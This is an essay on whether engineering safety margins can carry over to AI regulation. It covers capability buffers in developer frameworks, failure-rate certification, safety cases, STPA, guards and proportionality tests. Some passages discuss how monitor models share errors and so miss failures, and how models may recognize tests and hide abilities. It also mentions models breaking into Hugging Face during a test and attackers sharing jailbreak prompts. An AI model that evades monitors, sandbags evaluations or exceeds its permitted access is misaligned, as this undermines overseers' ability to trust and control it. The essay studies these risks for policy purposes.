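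Aircraft inspections follow the same logic. Inspectors have to find a crack before it grows to a dangerous length, so the time between inspections depends on how fast cracks grow. In 2025, Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro crossed the company's alert threshold for help with cyberattacks without reaching the critical level. The company's framework sets no fixed factor for the gap between the two, and the reliability of such a threshold depends on how accurately the developer forecasts the growth of a model's capabilities.

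| Framework | When the developer tests | Size of the margin |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Anthropic, 2023 | Every fourfold rise in effective compute, and every 3 months | Sixfold in effective compute |
| Google DeepMind, 2024 | Aim of every sixfold rise, and every 3 months of fine-tuning progress | "Adequate" |
| Anthropic, 2024 | After a fourfold rise or 6 months of other improvements | "Sufficiently" far below the threshold |
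| EU code, 2025 | At points the company chooses, with a full assessment before release | "Appropriate" |
| Anthropic, 2026 | Risk report every 3 to 6 months | No set size; the developer argues that risk is low |

### How much can a model improve after testing?

An AI model can become more capable without any change to its original training, whereas a wing doesn't get heavier after certification when someone finds a better way to use it. A user may find a better prompt, or a company may fine-tune the model for a particular job. A programmer may connect it to a web browser, or write software that lets it plan a task, try several approaches and check the results.

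In *AI Capabilities Can Be Significantly Improved Without Expensive Retraining*, Davidson, Denain and colleagues (2023) compare such improvements by their *compute-equivalent gain*, the factor by which a developer would have to increase training compute to get the same improvement. If a web browser helps a model as much as ten times the training compute would, the gain is 10. Most of the techniques they reviewed had gains above 5, and some above 20. Fine-tuning typically cost less than 1% as much as the original training.

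These figures are rough because Davidson and colleagues worked from published results rather than running their own experiments, and those results came from ordinary benchmarks, not dangerous tasks. A technique that helps with arithmetic may not help with chemistry. Still, a single good technique could use up most or all of a sixfold buffer.

Growth over time also matters. *Anthropic rewrote its RSP* quotes the company's 2024 estimate that training compute had been growing 4.2-fold a year, with better algorithms worth a further 2.8-fold and improvements after training another threefold. Together, these multiply to about 35-fold a year. The threefold figure was an informal estimate, and the critique suggests it may be too high.

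Suppose a regulator wants a buffer that will protect a finished model until its next assessment in six months. The model's training is over, so only the threefold yearly gain applies, and over half a year that is √3, or about 1.7. Suppose also that the evaluators missed one useful technique with a gain of 5. The buffer then has to be at least

5 × 1.7 ≈ 8.7

If the missed technique had a gain of 20, the buffer would have to be about 35. This assumes that the gains multiply, but two techniques may fix the same weakness.

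A buffer in effective compute also translates into time. At 35-fold growth a year, a factor of 6 corresponds to about six months of progress, 8.7 to about seven months, and 35 to a year. A developer that had to keep a 35-fold buffer would need its stronger safeguards ready about a year before its models reached the dangerous level, or would have to delay those models. If progress doubled in speed, in the sense Anthropic uses, a sixfold buffer would last about three months.

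Models with downloadable weights need a larger safety margin. A developer can't recall a model that people have copied onto their own computers, so the margin has to last for as long as anyone might use it. Threefold improvement each year for three years comes to a factor of 27, or 135 if one missed technique adds another factor of 5. These numbers are too uncertain to put in a law, but a single margin for all models would probably be too small for some or unnecessarily large for others.

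### Certifying a failure rate

A rule could limit how often a model fails instead of measuring how capable it is. In *Bounding the Black Box*, Levy and Perl (2026) propose a certificate modeled on aviation. A regulator first sets an acceptable failure rate and the range of inputs the certificate covers. The developer then shows by sampling that the system stays below that rate, without having to explain how it works internally.

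Their tool takes an input, such as a photo of a pedestrian, and makes many slightly altered copies, for example with glare or scratches on the lens. For each copy, it records how confident the system is in the wrong answer it rates most likely. If those scores follow a bell curve, or do so after a mathematical adjustment, the tool uses the curve to calculate the chance that an alteration will cause a mistake. It then averages the results over many photos and adds an allowance for sampling error.

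The number of samples needed for that allowance is

*n* = ln(1 / *α*) / (2*t*²)

where *t* is the largest error the regulator will tolerate in the estimated failure rate, and *α* is the chance that the true error is larger. To be 99% confident of being within one percentage point, a developer needs about 23,000 photos. This is practical for a narrow system, and a regulator could repeat the test.

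Levy and Perl use the example of automatic emergency braking with a target of one failure in a billion operating hours. If each photo stood for one hour, estimating the failure rate to within one in a billion would take about 2.3 billion billion photos, or roughly 73,000 years of testing at a million photos a second. Levy and Perl acknowledge that the formula is conservative, and a test that only looked for zero failures would need about 4.6 billion photos. Their example is a proof of concept, and they didn't certify a real braking system.

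The method is weaker for language models. When someone adds typing errors to a sentence, the scores often don't follow a bell curve, so the formal guarantee fails. The estimates can still be close. In one check, the tool's figure was off by 0.17 percentage points, but that error is 1.7 million times as large as a one-in-a-billion target.

A failure rate over random inputs is also a poor guide to the risk of deliberate misuse, which Levy and Perl exclude from the certificate. Attackers don't choose prompts at random. If one prompt in a million gets past a model's filters, an attacker only has to find it once and can then share it.

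The proposal improves on the EU code in one respect, which is that someone with public authority has to state the acceptable failure rate before testing starts. The developer therefore can't choose a standard that its model already meets. Regulators could try this now for systems that read X-rays or screen loan applications. Levy and Perl leave general-purpose models as an open problem.

### Safety cases

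When nobody can calculate a failure rate, a developer can still make a *safety case*, which is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe enough for a stated use. British nuclear regulation formally introduced the practice in 1965, and other industries have since adopted it. An AI developer might claim that a model can't help a beginner make a nerve agent, and support this with test results, an explanation of why the tests are good enough, and evidence that the filters work. Anthropic's "strong argument" and the justification in the EU code are close to safety cases.

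A safety case can explain why a margin is large enough, though it doesn't create the margin. NASA argued that a factor of 1.4 was enough because of flight restrictions and structural tests. An AI developer could likewise argue that a smaller margin is enough because only a few approved customers can use the model and staff can withdraw it within an hour.

Feakins, Habli and Morgan (2026), in *Clear, Compelling Arguments*, think that much of the work on AI safety cases uses the term without following enough of the method. In other industries, engineers start the safety case when they begin designing a system and update it until the system is retired. AI researchers have mostly written arguments about whether a finished model is safe to release. Feakins and colleagues compare this with aerospace, where engineers make a design safe through decisions throughout development and don't rely on successful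 test flights alone.

To limit the risk of a model helping someone make chemical weapons, an AI developer would consider what dangerous information goes into the training data, how later training changes the model's answers, what filters to add, and what to monitor after release. Someone would then have to accept responsibility for the remaining risk. A safety case written only at release can turn into "paper safety," in which people fill out documents to justify a decision they've already made.

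This criticism of relying on tests alone is persuasive. Tacoma Narrows and the Comet support it, since both needed a different design more than a larger numerical margin. But AI developers may not be able to do what Feakins and colleagues ask. Aerospace engineers usually know how a design change affects a part, while a developer who removes some chemistry from the training data can't predict nearly as well what the model will still be able to work out. Feakins and colleagues concede that many quantitative methods from other industries may work poorly for frontier AI, and their own example is illustrative rather than a completed case for a real model.

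They also describe a disagreement about whether safety cases help people think clearly. Ryan Greenblatt, an AI safety researcher, has argued that writing them harms reasoning and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues reply that a proper safety case consists largely of collecting evidence about risk throughout development. Both could be right if a case's quality depends on whether its author is free to conclude that the system isn't safe. A regulator or independent reviewer with the power to reject a case would help, but so far developers mostly judge their own.

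### When one model checks another

Many AI safeguards use a second model as a backup. A developer may have one model do a task and another look for signs of misuse or sabotage. In 2024, Anthropic described a plan for a small, cheap model to scan conversations and pass anything suspicious to a more capable one. People can't read millions of conversations, so an arrangement like this is probably unavoidable.

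Redundancy protects less than it seems to if the models make the same mistakes, as Knight and Leveson's student programmers did. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared more than 350 models. On one set of benchmark questions, when two models both got a question wrong, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time. If they had picked at random among three wrong options, they would have agreed a third of the time. Models from the same company tended to have more similar errors, as did more accurate models, even when they came from different companies.

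The 60% figure shows a weakness in using agreement as a check. A monitor that works out its own answer and raises an alarm only when the answers differ would raise no alarm on 60% of the questions that both models got wrong. The figure isn't the chance that a monitor will miss an attack, since it covers only those shared failures. *Great Models Think Alike and This Undermines AI Oversight* (Goel, Strüber and colleagues, 2025) found a related problem in models acting as judges, which gave higher scores to models whose mistakes resembled their own.

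A second model can still catch errors that only the first one makes. A rule could give developers credit for this, but they should measure how often both models miss the same planted problem instead of multiplying the models' separate failure rates. Even a small share of common failures can account for most of the cases where both models miss a problem.

### Models that recognize tests

Unlike an aircraft wing, an AI model may be able to distinguish a test from ordinary use. Recent models sometimes write during an evaluation that they may be undergoing one.

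A model may consider that it is being tested without acting differently. But if it does behave better when it detects a test, the result no longer predicts its behavior in use, and a larger margin on the test score may not help. Developers can try to estimate the gap left by ordinary under-elicitation from past mistakes, but a model that deliberately hid an ability could leave a gap of any size. Anthropic's current policy doesn't guarantee that its models won't commit sabotage, partly because they "may increasingly have the ability to detect and manipulate testing."

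Developers can make it harder for a model to hide what it can do. Anthropic's 2023 protocol called for training a model on tasks similar to the test and removing its tendency to refuse. This works better for finding out whether a model *can* do something dangerous than whether it *would* do so when it thought nobody was checking.

Regulators have already dealt with machines that could detect when they were being tested. Volkswagen programmed diesel cars to detect official emissions tests and run more cleanly during them. Researchers exposed the difference by measuring emissions on the road, and European regulators later made road tests part of the approval process. The nearest equivalent in the EU's AI code is monitoring after release, which includes giving independent evaluators access to the model and, where available, its written reasoning. Road tests worked because an extra hour of pollution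 did little harm, so they are a better guide to catching frequent small failures than to catching a rare catastrophic one.

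## Does the analogy fail because AI is new, general-purpose and poorly understood?

Anthropic dropped its sixfold buffer because it couldn't measure the gap reliably, which better tests might one day make possible. Some critics argue that the problem is more fundamental, because nobody can specify what a general AI should do, software can fail after a tiny change of input, a general-purpose model has no fixed use, and nobody can list its dangers in advance. People often group these objections together as "AI is different," but each has its own consequences for regulation.

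### Nobody can write the specification

Byrnes wrote *Are there lessons from high-reliability engineering for AGI safety?* in February 2026, drawing partly on his work as a physicist at an engineering firm from 2015 to 2021. His colleagues there built missile guidance systems and a sensor package that had to work inside the sun's outer atmosphere. He worked on early-stage designs and doesn't claim to be an expert in reliability. The specifications he saw required a sensor to report one quantity every set number of milliseconds, with noise and drift within stated limits, across a stated range of conditions.

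Suppose someone wants an AGI to found a company and run it for decades, as Jeff Bezos did. Nobody could have given Bezos a specification for a modern cloud computing business in 1994, because the idea didn't exist yet. He was valuable because he worked out what to do, and the AGI would be valuable for the same reason. Its owners would lack three things that high-reliability engineering needs: advance knowledge of its task, advance knowledge of the world it would be working in, and a model that predicts its decisions.

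Some readers reply that developers only have to specify what the AI must *not* do, as the law already does for human executives. Byrnes answers that a capable AI following the letter of a list of prohibitions will find loopholes, however long the list. If developers want it to follow the spirit, he argues, hundreds of pages of prohibitions add little to "Don't do bad things," and nobody knows how to build a system that reliably obeys even that.

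This may underestimate long specifications. One commenter points out that AI companies already write them for chatbots, to cover requests for medical advice, for example, and that they get longer as the models improve. Another thinks current models are fairly easy to align this way. But a model that usually follows its specification still falls far short of what Byrnes's colleagues would have accepted. He notes that nobody has made a language model that users can't *jailbreak*, or trick into ignoring its safeguards.

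Byrnes still thinks AI developers need engineering practices. His colleagues could test their solar sensor for heat and radiation, but it had to work the first time it entered the sun's atmosphere, and it did. He thinks the first AGIs able to spread around the world and entrench their own power will also have to behave well the first time. He calls engineering practices "the bare minimum" that makes this task very difficult instead of hopeless. He admits he doesn't know how to apply them, and guesses that the specification would have to describe the AI's motives more than its actions.

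So Byrnes rejects Achiam's remedy but accepts part of the complaint, which he directs at OpenAI and the other companies racing to build AGI. Regulators would deny a certificate to an aircraft maker that couldn't predict what its autopilot would do, rather than make certification easier. By the same reasoning, the missing specification is a reason not to build the AGI, and a poor argument for regulating it lightly.

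The answer depends on whether the first serious AI failure would be irreversible. If it wouldn't be, developers can learn by trial and error, as boilermakers did. Byrnes doesn't think gradual progress guarantees that they can. If people fear that a nuclear weapon of a certain size could ignite the atmosphere, he writes, it doesn't help to set off one a tenth as powerful and then one a fifth as powerful. Before the first atomic test in 1945, physicists could calculate from theory that the atmosphere wouldn't ignite. AI developers have no comparable theory for their own worst case, although critics can reply that developers also have less reason to think it is possible.

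Another group of commenters wants to start with narrower goals. One suggests aiming for 99.99% success on a narrow task that a language model completes in a single step, since vehicle engineers make cars much safer without solving every problem that cars cause. Byrnes compares this approach to engineering a car for a dry, warm indoor track at under 10 kilometers per hour. He distinguishes reliability, which is doing a specific thing in a specific situation, from robustness, which is continuing to work when the situation changes. For example, a car that is 99.99% reliable on the track might be 10% reliable in cold rain.

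Both sides are partly right, because they have different products in mind. A hospital that uses a model to sort referral letters can limit it to familiar cases by sending anything unusual to a person, but a company that wants an agent to run a business can't restrict it that way. Another suggestion is to apply reliability engineering to the things around the AI, such as a switch, isolated from any network, that cuts power to its data center. Engineers know how to make such a switch very reliable, but someone would still have to know when to use it, and it wouldn't help once a copy of the model was running elsewhere.

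### Software can fail on a tiny change

In June 1985 the computer scientist David Parnas resigned from a panel advising the US government on "Star Wars," its planned defense against nuclear missiles. *Software Aspects of Strategic Defense Systems* (Parnas, 1985) explains why he thought nobody could make the system's software trustworthy. Part of the explanation applies to software in general. Continuous functions describe most traditional engineering products, so a small change in the input always causes a small change in the output. Software has a vast number of separate states, and the functions that describe it aren't continuous.

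A shelf that sags 2 millimeters under 20 kilograms of books will sag about 2.1 millimeters under 21. But a bank's program might contain the instruction "if the balance is below zero, close the account," which does nothing at a balance of zero and closes the account at one cent less. If the shelf holds 60 kilograms, it can also hold 30 or 45, but testing the program on one balance shows much less about how it handles others, and a large program contains thousands of such instructions.

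This is why a factor of safety has no obvious meaning for most software. Programs usually fail because of a particular combination of events rather than too much of any one thing, so an engineer can't make the account-closing rule 1.5 times stronger.

Parnas did see some use for spare capacity. He had known software to cope with partial failures under four conditions: the system has spare capacity, past experience predicts the likely failures, parts fail rarely and independently, and the system can miss a deadline without lasting harm. He thought missile defense met none of these conditions.

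He also drew the contrast a little too sharply. He wrote that a continuous system "can contain no hidden surprises," provided its components stay within their normal range. The bridge deck at Tacoma Narrows was a continuous system, and it still surprised its designers. Some software also responds to small changes in input with only small changes in output. For example, if every price in a list changes by at most a dollar, the price at each position in the sorted list also changes by at most a dollar.

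Neural networks fall somewhere between the shelf and the bank's program. They consist mostly of smooth arithmetic, so small changes in the numbers they receive don't have to cause jumps. Furuya, Murari and Schönlieb (2026), in *Approximation Theory for Lipschitz Continuous Transformers*, study transformers, the type of network behind most language models, that have a fixed limit on how fast their output can change:

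change in output ≤ *K* × change in input

A network can have a real factor of safety if there is a limit on how much its output can change when its input changes. Suppose a car's braking network scores "brake" 6 points higher than "don't brake," and this lead can change by at most 10 points for each unit of disturbance in the image. No disturbance smaller than 0.6 units can reverse the decision. If engineers expect glare and dirt to cause disturbances of up to 0.4 units, the factor of safety is 1.5.

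Furuya and colleagues prove that transformers built this way can still approximate any function that respects the same kind of limit. Nobody has yet shown that a frontier model built this way would be as capable as one without the limit. It is also hard to define a small change in language. Adding "don't" to "pay the invoice" reverses the instruction, while "cancel my subscription" and "end my plan" request the same action in quite different words.

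Language models have sometimes proved fragile, which counts against Parnas's critics. Su, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *A single character can make or break your LLM evals*, gave models a few worked examples before each multiple-choice question and changed only the character separating the examples. They tried 30 characters, including the comma and the hash sign. On a widely used test of general knowledge, three small models scored 18 to 29 percentage points higher with the best character than with the worst. OpenAI's GPT-4o scored 79% with "@" and 33% with "?", when guessing among four options would score about 25%.

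GPT-4o averaged 69% across all the characters, so the question mark was an unusually bad case, but safety margins are meant to cover such cases. In one comparison, a model almost nine times larger was no less sensitive. Telling the model which character to expect did help.

These were 2024 models, and newer ones are better in some ways. *Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (Rabanser, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026) tested 15 models released between early 2024 and mid-2026 on customer service and general assistant tasks. Most coped well when the researchers deliberately made tools fail or changed the format of the data. Rephrasing the instructions without changing their meaning should make no difference, but it caused more trouble, though the latest models handled it modestly better.

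Rabanser and colleagues also ran each task five times and scored its consistency as

(2*p* − 1)²

where *p* is the share of runs that succeeded. A model that always succeeds scores 1, and so does one that always fails, because its users at least know what to expect. A model that succeeds four times out of five scores only 0.36. Consistency remained low, and smaller models often matched or beat larger ones. Stable answers may not show that a model is stable inside, either. Qin, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating and Explaining Prompt Sensitivity of LLMs Using Interactions*, found that trivial changes to a prompt could greatly alter how parts of the input combined to produce an answer, even when the answer stayed the same.

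A numerical margin is more feasible when individual failures are unpredictable but follow a pattern across many queries, as they can. Suppose each query has a one-in-a-million chance of producing a dangerous answer. A developer who tests 1,000 queries has only about a 0.1% chance of seeing one. Over a million queries from the public, the chance of at least one rises to about 63%.

*Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (Jones, Tong and colleagues, 2025) presents a way to predict such failures from small tests. The researchers estimate each test query's chance of producing the unwanted behavior, take the ten highest, and extend the trend to larger numbers of queries. Engineers use the same branch of statistics to estimate the worst storm in a century from a few decades of weather records. When the researchers used 900 queries to forecast the highest risk among 90,000, 86% of their misuse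 forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value.

A regulator could use this to set a margin on *use*, for example by requiring acceptable forecasts for ten times as many queries as the developer expects. But an error of up to a factor of ten would be too large for a margin like the 1.5 used for aircraft to cover. The forecasts also assume that future queries resemble the tested ones, and Byrnes expects that assumption to fail. Parnas's objection therefore rules out a single factor of safety for every input, but it still allows margins on how often a model fails in familiar conditions.

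### Should rules apply to the motor or the blender?

Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded Google Brain and Coursera, told a US Senate forum that regulators should distinguish a technology from its applications. The electric motor is a technology, and a blender or electric car that contains one is an application. People want medical devices to be safe and lending software to be fair, so regulators can write a suitable rule for each. Ng compared rules for large AI models to rules for high-horsepower motors.

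Ng wrote about SB 1047, California's vetoed bill, in TIME, where he added a dialysis machine and a guided bomb to the list of things a motor can power. He argued that an AI provider can't guarantee that nobody will misuse its technology, because it can't control what other people do with it. Ng has a stake in several AI start-ups. But *How should AI be regulated?* notes that Arvind Narayanan, a Princeton computer scientist who is much more skeptical of the industry's claims, also favors regulating applications.

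Aviation gives this view more support than Ng mentions. Bloomfield and Rushby explain that safety engineers treat safety as a property of a whole system in its surroundings, because that is where people get hurt. The FAA certifies an aircraft with software doing a specific job on board, not the software by itself. A factor of safety also needs an expected load, and a model that writes poems for one customer and summarizes medical records for another has no single expected load.

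However, the FAA issues separate certificates for engines. Electric motors must also pass their own tests, such as the high-voltage test of their insulation. A motor with bad insulation can shock someone whether it is in a blender or a dialysis machine, and the blender's maker may have no good way to fix it. Engineering rules therefore cover a component for the dangers it brings to every product, and cover each product for its other dangers.

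Jeremie Harris, co-founder of the AI security company Gladstone AI, made a similar distinction in testimony to a Canadian parliamentary committee, published on openparliament.ca. He agreed that some risks need rules for applications. But he said nobody can list all the uses of a general-purpose model, and that the more extreme risks come "irreducibly" from the model itself.

The Hugging Face break-in is a good example of a danger that comes from the model itself. OpenAI's models broke in during a test, before there was a product, so a rule for applications would not have applied. Biased loan decisions are at the other extreme, since they depend on the lender's data and on how the lender uses the model's advice. Help with making weapons falls in between, because a company can limit a cooking chatbot to cooking, but that doesn't restrict other products built on the same model.

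Rules for applications can also miss a common-cause failure. If ten thousand small businesses use the same model, each regulator might see only a minor risk, but one flaw in the model could affect all the businesses on the same day. Bloomfield and Rushby warn that minor risks may become intolerable when reproduced on a vast scale.

### Nobody can list the dangers

Bronwyn Howell, who studies technology regulation at Victoria University of Wellington, argues in *Can AI Regulation Really Make Us Safe(r)?* that regulators are using the wrong tools. Howell writes that risk management presumes "known consequences and quantifiable risks." When people don't know what a technology will do, regulators tend to manage the dangers they remember from the previous technology.

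Her example is the red-flag rule for early cars. She attributes the rule to fear of runaway horses, not of heavy steam engines, but either way it addressed an older danger. She adds that pedestrians learned to watch for the flag and so didn't learn how to behave around fast cars. A rule based on the wrong danger can therefore delay a technology's benefits and give people a false sense of security.

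*Regulating AI* (Pethokoukis and Howell, 2024), an interview, contrasts AI with medicines. A drug company knows who might be harmed, mainly the people who take the drug, and its tests give it a good idea of what dose is unsafe. It also has contracts with the companies that handle its product. An AI model may include software from strangers and end up in products its developer has never heard of.

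Medicines are a less helpful example for Howell than they seem. In 1960 a company applied to sell thalidomide in the United States as a sedative. Frances Kelsey, the reviewer at the Food and Drug Administration, kept asking for better evidence of safety, though she didn't know about the drug's most serious danger when she began. By late 1961 doctors in other countries had linked it to severe birth defects, and it never went on general sale in the US. The rule requiring the company to produce evidence of safety protected people from a danger nobody had listed.

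But drug trials work partly because a drug does much the same thing in the next thousand patients as in the last thousand. A model may do something new when users connect it to other software, so a trial would show less about how it will behave later. Howell is therefore right that a list of AI hazards will be incomplete, and that a rule consisting of such a list could miss the worst hazard. She goes too far when she writes that managing for uncertainty would mean never permitting the innovation. The FAA approves new aircraft systems under uncertainty and asks for extra caution until there is more experience with them.

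Howell also pointed out in 2024 that Stanford researchers had counted only 123 harmful AI incidents in the previous year, a tiny share of all uses. She thought developers already had good reason not to release anything harmful. But a low rate of small incidents is weak evidence about the risk of rare disasters, and the break-ins of 2026 happened at companies that had the incentives she described.

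As an alternative, Howell suggests learning from Elinor Ostrom, a political economist who studied how communities share resources such as fisheries and irrigation water. Users, developers and the public would take part in managing AI, and the developer wouldn't bear all the risk. This approach suits a technology that nobody fully controls, but it is less useful when the problem is a model that one company hasn't released.

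### Preparing to recover

Narayanan and his Princeton colleague Sayash Kapoor, who describe AI as a "normal technology," instead respond to uncertainty by emphasizing *resilience*, the ability to absorb a failure and recover from it. Selbst and Venkatasubramanian (2025) write in *Distinguishing Predictive and Generative AI in Regulation* that people with the "normal technology" view would rather strengthen existing rules and institutions than intervene drastically.

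Resilience is attractive because it requires less foresight than a safety margin. A hospital that can treat patients using paper records is better prepared for a computer failure, whether the cause is a criminal, a faulty update or an AI agent. Its managers don't have to predict the cause or how bad the failure will be.

Bloomfield and Rushby distinguish resilience to the events a system is designed for from resilience to anything beyond them. In the British power failure of August 2019, the grid's backup was the first kind. When losses exceeded that backup, automatic switches cut off some customers, which was closer to the second kind. The second kind is harder to engineer. It often needs spare resources and a mixture of different systems, which cost more and can weaken the first kind.

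Those switches exist because grid rules require them, so resilience isn't an alternative to regulation. Resilience also doesn't help much if people can't undo the harm. Bloomfield and Rushby give the leak of a secret as an example of an unrecoverable loss, and the theft of a model's weights would be such a leak. Narayanan and Kapoor's approach is most convincing for the many AI failures that resemble a power cut, but it starts too late for someone who shares Byrnes's fears.

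### Which engineering methods can still help?

Bloomfield and Rushby, who have worked on safety-critical systems for decades, don't dismiss the engineering approach, but they don't think it transfers easily to AI. They divide it into eight steps. Five depend on knowing where a system will operate: describing its surroundings, stating what it must do, finding the hazards, setting safety requirements, and checking that the requirements deal with the hazards. Two more depend on knowing how the system works, because engineers must specify its workings and then verify them. The last step is a safety case, which rests on the other seven.

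The first five steps are hard for a general-purpose model because its developer doesn't know how it will be used. Machine learning makes the next two hard because nobody knows in detail how the model works. Developers are left mostly with testing the model from the outside, including *red-teaming*, in which people deliberately try to make it misbehave. Bloomfield and Rushby think such tests give "very low confidence." They also doubt that more effort from developers would be enough, because critical systems need different methods from everyday ones.

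They suggest dealing with the lack of defined uses by working through the full process for a set of representative applications, including ordinary ones. They recommend making up for the limited understanding of AI by adding a *guard*, a simpler device that checks what the AI does and blocks anything unsafe. Similarly, nuclear reactor operators measure a few things, such as temperature, pressure and flow, without having to follow every event in the core, and the protection system shuts the reactor down if any of these measurements leaves its safe range.

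An AI that runs a chemical plant could have a guard of this kind. If a tank bursts at 30 units of pressure, the guard might release pressure at 10, whatever commands the AI gives. This gives the tank a factor of safety of 3 without anyone having to understand the AI. It is probably the most direct way to apply engineering margins to AI, but it works only when checking an action is easier than choosing it. For example, no instrument like a pressure gauge can show whether ten thousand lines of code contain a hidden way in for hackers.

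Engineers can also search for hazards more systematically, which partly answers Howell. Mylius (2025), in *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA*, finds that AI companies mention workshops and expert discussions but don't describe a structured method. Aviation and other hazardous industries already use such a method, called Systems-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA). Analysts begin with the losses they want to prevent, then map who or what controls each part of the system and ask how each action could cause harm.

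Suppose a bank uses an AI agent to freeze suspicious payments. The agent might fail to freeze a fraudulent payment, freeze a legitimate one, act after the money has gone, or keep an account frozen too long. Analysts can then look for possible causes of each failure, including mistakes by staff and delays between departments, without knowing how the model works inside.

Mylius tried the method on one published AI scenario and concluded that it can find causes that less structured analysis may miss. In an earlier trial on ordinary software, two Google engineers working part-time for five months found defects behind at least four major incidents. The method makes the list of hazards longer and easier for an outsider to check, but it doesn't produce a probability or the size of a margin. Neither result shows that analysts would find AI's worst hazard.

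Rabanser and colleagues suggest another adaptation, which is to demand more reliability as an AI system gets more freedom to act. An agent that succeeds on 90% of tasks and fails unpredictably on the others may be useful to someone who checks its work but unacceptable if it runs unattended. An organization could set minimum scores for consistency and safety before using an agent outside a trial. Narayanan and Kapoor co-wrote this proposal, so their interest in resilience doesn't rule out engineering-style thresholds.

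The broadest defense of imperfect analogies comes from research on nuclear technology. Hatz (2025), in *The Nuclear Analogy in AI Governance Research*, reviewed 43 works that use nuclear history to draw lessons for AI. They acknowledge that AI differs greatly from nuclear technology. AI is general-purpose and changes quickly, private companies dominate it, and software is harder to detect and monitor than nuclear material. Hatz argues that the comparison is still useful because it supplies concepts, identifies policies that failed, and makes ambitious proposals easier to discuss. It is also useful to learn that a nuclear policy wouldn't work for AI.

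Hatz found the works on domestic safety rules quite optimistic about adapting proven frameworks from nuclear power and other industries. One proposal would make developers show that certain risks from their activities stay below a set threshold, as nuclear operators must. But the optimism may partly reflect Hatz's choice to leave out works that discussed the analogy without making recommendations for AI.

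This defense also covers less than advocates of strict regulation need. An analogy used to raise good questions, such as what load a margin multiplies or who checks it, can tolerate many differences. But arguing that AI should face rules at least as strict as those for aircraft uses aviation as a template, and Hatz acknowledges that transferring a policy directly requires close similarity.

### What each objection rules out

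| Objection | Effect on a numerical margin | Effect on the case for strict rules |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Nobody can specify what a general AI should do | Rules it out for general agents, but not for narrow functions | Strengthens it if the first serious failure could be irreversible |
| A tiny change of input can cause a failure | Rules out one factor for all inputs, but not margins on failure rates | Strengthens it, because passing a test proves less |
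| A general-purpose model has no fixed use | Rules out one number for all uses | Weakens it for dangers that come from the use, but not for those the model carries everywhere |
| Nobody can list the dangers | Rules out a margin against dangers nobody has identified | Weakens it for detailed rules, but not for a duty to produce evidence or limit damage |

The objections weaken the case for specific numerical safety margins much more than the case for strict rules. Being unable to measure a danger is no reason to think it is small. A critic who wants lighter rules needs a further reason, such as evidence that AI failures will be recoverable or that strict rules would sacrifice too many benefits. LeCun's comparison with jets, for example, depends on the assumption that there will be time for "iterative refinements."

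Advocates of strict regulation can't take a safety factor of 1.5 or 3 from engineering and apply it to a general-purpose model, but they can still ask a developer for evidence before release, or for a guard wherever one would work. A company could probably supply engineering-grade evidence now for a narrow system that reads X-rays. Nobody knows how to produce such evidence for an agent meant to run a business by itself, so a rule requiring it would in effect ban these agents until someone found out how, and the rule's supporters would have to defend it as a ban.

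## How strict a rule is proportionate?

A ban gives up whatever good the technology would have done, and a rule that nobody can yet satisfy is a ban in effect. Lawyers and economists have tests for deciding when a rule demands too much. The European Union uses a three-part legal test, and the United States uses one that is mostly a calculation of costs and benefits.

### The two tests

In *The Queen/Ministry of Agriculture, Fisheries and Food, ex parte FEDESA and Others* (1990), drug makers challenged a ban on fattening livestock with certain hormones. The Court of Justice, the EU's highest court, held that a ban is lawful only if it is proportionate. It must suit a legitimate aim, be the least onerous measure that would work, and not have disadvantages out of proportion to the aim.

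Applied to the ladder of strictness, the second condition would rule out licensing AI models if independent audits protected people equally well, but not if audits protected them less. The court upheld the hormone ban even though the science was disputed, and said it would strike down such a measure only if it was "manifestly inappropriate." The test therefore leaves lawmakers a lot of room and doesn't produce a number.

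Since 1993, an executive order that Lisa Robinson of Harvard describes has required American agencies to assess, where they can, the costs and benefits of their major rules. The order doesn't bind Congress, so an AI bill doesn't need such an assessment, but a new AI regulator in the Commerce Department would have to assess its own major rules.

To compare lives with dollars, agencies use the *value of a statistical life*, which is based on what people would pay to slightly reduce their own risk of dying and doesn't put a price on a particular person. If each of 100,000 people would pay $142 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of dying, the value is $14.2 million, the total they would pay to prevent one expected death. That is also the current figure in the US Department of Transportation's *Departmental Guidance on Valuation of a Statistical Life in Economic Analysis* (2021), which the department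 updates each year. In 2012 the figure was $9.1 million.

The answer also depends on how much an agency discounts the future. The White House budget office lowered its standard rate to 2% a year in 2023, then went back to its 2003 guidance in early 2025, as *Comparing the draft and final Circular A-4* recounts. The older guidance uses 3% and 7%. Preventing a death ten years from now counts about half as much as preventing one today at a 7% rate, and about four-fifths as much at 2%. The older guidance therefore gives less weight to the benefits of a rule against dangers still some years away.

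There is now also a dispute over how to treat uncertain benefits. In January 2026 the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) stopped putting a dollar value on the deaths and illnesses prevented by its rules on two air pollutants, according to Bloomberg Law's *EPA Clean Air Rules to No Longer Gauge Savings to Human Health* (2026). The agency said its past estimates were too uncertain. Hubbell and Krupnick (2026), in *How the US Environmental Protection Agency Got It Wrong About Monetizing Benefits*, point out that costs are uncertain too, and that the EPA's first analysis under the new approach discusses cost uncertainty in only six lines while still counting the costs in dollars.

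They have the better argument, because an uncertain benefit still has some value. Ignoring uncertain benefits would also rule out regulation to prevent an AI catastrophe without any evidence, since that benefit is far less certain than cleaner air, and a rule whose benefits don't count can never be worth its cost.

### Precaution and proportionality in the same code

Developers who sign the EU's code of practice accept two principles that can conflict. One recital in the European Commission's text says that assessing and reducing risks, including the level of detail in a company's reports, should be proportionate to those risks. Another endorses the precautionary principle, which holds that a lack of scientific certainty about a serious danger does not justify delaying protection.

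A company can't make its efforts proportionate to a risk it hasn't estimated. Precaution is for cases without a good estimate. Garnett and Parsons's *Multi-Case Review of the Application of the Precautionary Principle* describes it as a basis for acting when scientific uncertainty prevents a full analysis of risks or costs and benefits.

Suppose a company tests whether a new model could help a beginner grow a dangerous virus. The evaluators have only two weeks and find no sign that it could. The company could cite the code to argue that light protections are proportionate because nobody has shown a risk, while an official could cite it to argue that precaution calls for strong ones because the risk hasn't been ruled out. In this case the code gives the official more support, because another recital says that companies will often need state-of-the-art measures unless a simpler method can "conclusively"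 rule the risk out. The precaution recital itself concludes only that companies should extrapolate current trends when they look for risks.

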